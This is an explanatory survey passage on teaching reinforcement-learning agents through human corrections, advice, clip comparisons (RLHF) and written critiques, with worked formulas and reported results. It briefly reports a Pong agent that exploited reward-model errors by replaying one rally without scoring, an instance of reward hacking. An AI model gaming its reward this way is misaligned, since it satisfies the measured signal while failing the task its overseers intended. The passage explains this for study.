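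In the tilted cup example, the learner could not represent what the teacher was correcting. A push contains more information than a verdict, but the learner could interpret it only as a preference about height. The best solution is to create the missing feature from the correction itself. The system that Bahety and colleagues built does this by writing a program to measure a mug's tilt, though it cannot do the same for force.

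That system also sets its own threshold for too much tilt, using the smallest violation it finds in the moments just before people took over. If the lowest tilt was 20 degrees before one takeover and 25 before another, it starts steering the robot at 20 degrees. People who step in late could therefore teach it to tolerate too much tilt. The original model stays unchanged and the penalty applies only in the relevant situation, which helps protect the robot's other behaviour.

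A learner may understand a teacher's message and still stop following it after further training. In Radiation World, a learner might follow advice to take the safe route until it discovers that the other route earns two more points. Potential-based shaping allows this by design, because it prevents both bad advice and a teacher's legitimate preference from changing which behaviour is best. Krening and Feigh warn that teachers may feel powerless when an agent eventually disregards their instructions.

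One approach lets only the teacher overwrite advice. The agent follows advice where it has any and learns from reward everywhere else. In simulations where each instruction lasted up to five steps, two instructions, "down" and "right", produced the 10-step route on every run. Four instructions produced the safer 12-step route, also on every run.

But mistakes last too. In another simulation, the agent carried advice over to squares next to walls and kept running into the walls, because the simulated teacher gave advice on only 20% of steps and rarely corrected the problem. Krening and Feigh expect a person to notice quickly and step in. That is likely when the agent is visibly stuck against a wall, but Solomon and colleagues' participants often missed harm that appeared only on boards they had not seen.

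## Why these methods stayed niche

Few people outside research have taught an agent by praising it while it acts or by writing rules for it. More people have used demonstrations, corrections and comparisons (saying which of two behaviours they prefer). Any explanation of why some methods stayed niche also has to account for why these did not.

### Which methods came into use

Researchers cite methods they remember, whether or not anybody uses them. Bahrpeyma's review, for example, lists TAMER, policy shaping, COACH and Deep TAMER as methods of interactive human shaping, and the newest of the four dates from 2017.

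Accounts of how people now train AI systems are better evidence. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe reinforcement learning as a basic part of training language models. They say the usual signal is a single bit, which marks an answer as right or wrong or records which of two answers is preferred. Learning from such preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list work that has used RLHF to make answers safer and more factual and to improve generated images. In robotics, operators' interventions have become a common source of training data, and the robot maker XPENG led one of the 2026 studies of them. XPENG's involvement shows that a manufacturer is investing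 in the method, but not how many robots on sale were trained this way.

There is little comparable evidence for live praise or written rules. Nearly all the experiments took place in games or on single robots, and the trainers were either recruited by the researchers or the researchers themselves. Cobot is a rare exception. A company could still be using these methods without publishing anything about them.

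Five premises together could explain this pattern:

- A person's live attention is expensive, and faster computers do not make it cheaper.
- A simpler signal, the comparison, worked well enough.
- Teaching brought its gains early, while agents that learned alone often ended higher.
- The studies were too small and too different from one another to persuade other researchers.
- Each task needed its own advice language, features or interface.

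### The price of attention

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the costs of computing and labour. Training an agent on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. The five hours of human judgements it needed would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. If computing became ten times cheaper and the cost of labour stayed the same, labour's share of the total would rise from 59% to 94%.

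Five hours were enough only because nobody had to watch the agent practise. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to become good at an Atari game, and a COACH agent learns only while a trainer gives it feedback. Paying a trainer the same wage to watch for 2,000 hours would cost more than $14,000. Faster computers mainly help with one of the four resources that teaching uses, the agent's own steps.

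A trainer does not have to stay for as long as the agent learns. TAMER learned a model of its trainer's judgments as early as 2008, and in GUIDE a network replaced the human rater after ten minutes. The demand on a trainer's attention is therefore a much weaker objection to learning from people in general than to methods that need a person throughout.

### Comparing clips instead of watching live

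Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or turn into a formula, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. Their system runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's practice, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot compare them.
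3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict a reward for each step that fits the person's answers so far.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. As in Pref-GUIDE, the predicted probability P₁ that the person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), and P₂ is 1 − P₁. Training looks for the reward model with the smallest

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂]

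where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person prefers the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they call the clips equal, both are ½. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare.

Suppose the robot goes north from b1 to b2 and then to b3 in one clip, and north from b1 to b2 and then east into the stairwell in the other. The model predicts total rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, so P₁ is 0.40. The person prefers the first clip, which gives a loss of 0.91. If training changes the totals to 1.0 and −0.4, P₁ rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. Both clips contain the step from b1 to b2, so its reward cancels out and the person's preference changes only the predicted rewards for the second steps.

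Because people sometimes click the wrong button, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the predicted probability from P₁ to 0.9P₁ + 0.05. The new probability can't fall below 5%, so one careless answer adds at most about 3 to the loss, even when P₁ is close to 0.

The researchers also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs the models disagreed on most. In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

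#### What the comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, according to the published abstract. Their contractors, who had read one or two sentences about the task, took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons by a simulated judge nearly matched agents that received the true reward. People's comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, except in a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

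Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With simulated answers, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. People gave 5,500 answers per game, which often worked about as well as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, human answers worked better than the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking one.

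Three behaviours had no existing reward. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

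#### What the method kept from TAMER

As in TAMER, a program learns to predict people's judgements and the agent trains on those predictions, so a teacher only has to recognise good behaviour. But the teacher no longer watches live or judges single actions, and the program selects what they judge. Unlike a TAMER agent, this agent maximises predicted reward over time, so it has to solve the credit assignment problem itself. It can do this because it practises without a person.

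Looking ahead also lets the agent exploit mistakes in the reward model. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people rate such habits lower when they appear.

Asking people for comparisons instead of scores did little harm, even though a comparison carries less information. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Even with a simulated judge that knew the exact scores, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, because reward sizes varied too much for the network to predict them easily. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) adds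 that people find it hard to judge a single action by a robot whose body is unlike their own.

Comparisons worked well enough to spread, but richer signals could still help. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations. The agent first learned from human demonstrations, and the reward model was then trained to rate these above clips of the agent's own play.

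Kompatscher and colleagues argue that comparing one pair at a time is laborious and doesn't let people choose what they compare. Their interface shows all the recorded behaviours in a branching chart, so a person can pick two groups and compare them in one step. Experts expressed 86.7% more preferences this way than with single pairs. In simulations of six robot tasks, the final agents earned 69.34% more reward.

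### When learning alone ended higher

In Tetris, the best programs that learned without a trainer ended up scoring far higher than TAMER's agents. A researcher who could leave such a program running overnight had little reason to spend an hour training an agent by hand.

However, agents trained on comparisons also fell short in Breakout and Space Invaders, and training on comparisons became standard anyway. A lower final score matters only if the task has a score for an agent to learn from. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, so an agent cannot learn these without people. Researchers who studied live teaching needed a score to measure their results, so they mostly chose games that had one, where people had the least to add.

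Nor did human input always lead to a worse final result, as the Mountain Car agents that combined praise with the task's reward showed.

### Small studies that were hard to compare

Many studies of live teaching had only a few trainers, and they used different tasks, features and kinds of message. Najar and Chetouani observed in 2020 that separate research communities had mostly studied different forms of advice. Researchers had never tried some methods designed for praise and blame with instructions, or some designed for instructions with praise and blame, although many would work with both. For example, all eight of Knox and Stone's ways of combining praise with reward could use instructions instead of praise. Designers therefore had few direct comparisons to help them choose between kinds of message.

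The lack of shared tests probably held back live teaching more than the small number of trainers did. Christiano and colleagues' study also had little evidence from people, but other researchers still adopted its method. Christiano's team had tested it on 15 tasks, nearly all of them common benchmarks, and reported results for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Their simulated judge also let others repeat most of the experiments without recruiting anyone. GUIDE's study with 50 trainers came only in 2024, when comparisons were already the standard method for language models.

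### A new language for every task

Maclin and Shavlik's agent could take advice only in terms a designer had defined. Najar and Chetouani point out that writing a rule also requires knowledge of the task, the surroundings and the robot's sensors and motors.

A program can learn what messages mean, but this takes preparation as well. Najar and Chetouani describe three approaches:

| How the program learns the meaning | What someone must supply first |
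|---|---|
| From translated examples | Many sentences paired with the matching commands |
| From examples of the task | Demonstrations paired with instructions |
| By trial and error | A reward function that shows whether an interpretation worked |

Trial and error is awkward for a designer who wanted advice because a good reward was hard to write. In a 2013 experiment, a robot learned both its task and the meaning of its teacher's spoken words, but it started with a list of possible tasks.

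The need for a special language is a better explanation for why rules stayed niche than for why live praise did. People can give live praise with two buttons, which take little design work, and Najar and Chetouani consider evaluative feedback generally easier to set up than a reward function. Demonstrations spread even though they can require a motion-capture suit or a robot that people can steer by hand. Designers evidently accept a demanding interface if they can reuse the data it produces.

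### Critics that write in plain language

Researchers can test this premise with language models, which can read criticism without anyone translating it first. Song and colleagues trained a model on written critiques in February 2026. During training, the model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. After training, it has to do well on the first try, without a critique.

Rewarding both attempts in the usual way mostly improved the second, because the model learned to use critiques but not to do well without them. Song and colleagues therefore developed two other methods.

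In self-distillation, the model learns to give its revised answer straight away. Let x be the question alone, y the revised answer, and A the reward for y minus the average reward for the first attempts. The update is

θ ← θ + α A ∇log π(y | x)

This update has the same form as COACH's, with A in place of the trainer's feedback. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, so their average reward is 0.25, and all eight revisions are right. Each revision then has an A of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the model becomes more likely to give such answers on the first attempt. If the researchers had instead subtracted the revisions' own average, which is 1, every A would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the revisions.

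In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique of its own answer. Training adds a penalty of −log p(critique | question, answer), multiplied by a constant, to the usual objective. Lampinen and colleagues' agents also learned from explanations by predicting them. A model trained this way can later criticise and revise its own answers, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

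The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. The table gives first-attempt results, as percentages for the puzzles and mathematics and on a scale from 1 to 10 for writing. "Reward only" is GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. The next column is GRPO with critiques between attempts.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critiques to read | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
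|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (a number puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (a route through a grid) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
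| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest on two of the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. In one Shortest Path example, the model answered that a grid had no route, but it found one on its second try after a critique identified a legal downward move it had missed. With reward alone, it got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid, because a reward of 0 did not indicate what else to try. Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

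Qwen3-235B, a language model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, wrote these critiques. It was told to analyse the answer step by step and give concrete hints in under 200 words. This removes the need for human attention as well as the translator, but a larger model can also pass on its own skill at the task, so the gains may overstate what an ordinary user's comments would achieve. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

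A later study, Kara and Ersoy's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), suggests which parts of a critique are useful. A fixed critic commented on each step of a model's reasoning, and the model trained with these comments scored 16.11 points higher than one trained on right-or-wrong rewards and 5.27 points higher than one that learned from the reference solution. The comments mainly changed the steps where the reasoning failed and left the correct steps alone.

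*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used an expert's written critiques to train a reward model that takes over grading from the expert. The reward model recovered about 80% of the performance gap whether it learned from the critiques alone or from critiques, deliberations and scores together, so an expert who writes critiques may not need to give scores as well.

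People already write a great deal of criticism when they use chatbots. In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, noted that developers typically discard it, and trained models on it directly. Their method shows the model the user's next message and asks how likely each word of the earlier answer now seems. For each token, the advantage is

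A = log [p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation)]

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of a token in the explanation from 0.5 to 0.1, that token's advantage is log 0.2, or about −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its advantage is about +0.4. To turn the complaint into this training signal, the method uses only a short instruction telling the model to use the later message as a guide.

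Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, one model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, and the others' rose by 0.9 to 2.6 points. Scores for following precise instructions rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The model with the largest gain fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and programming questions. The users had been talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the four models were learning from complaints about answers other models had written.
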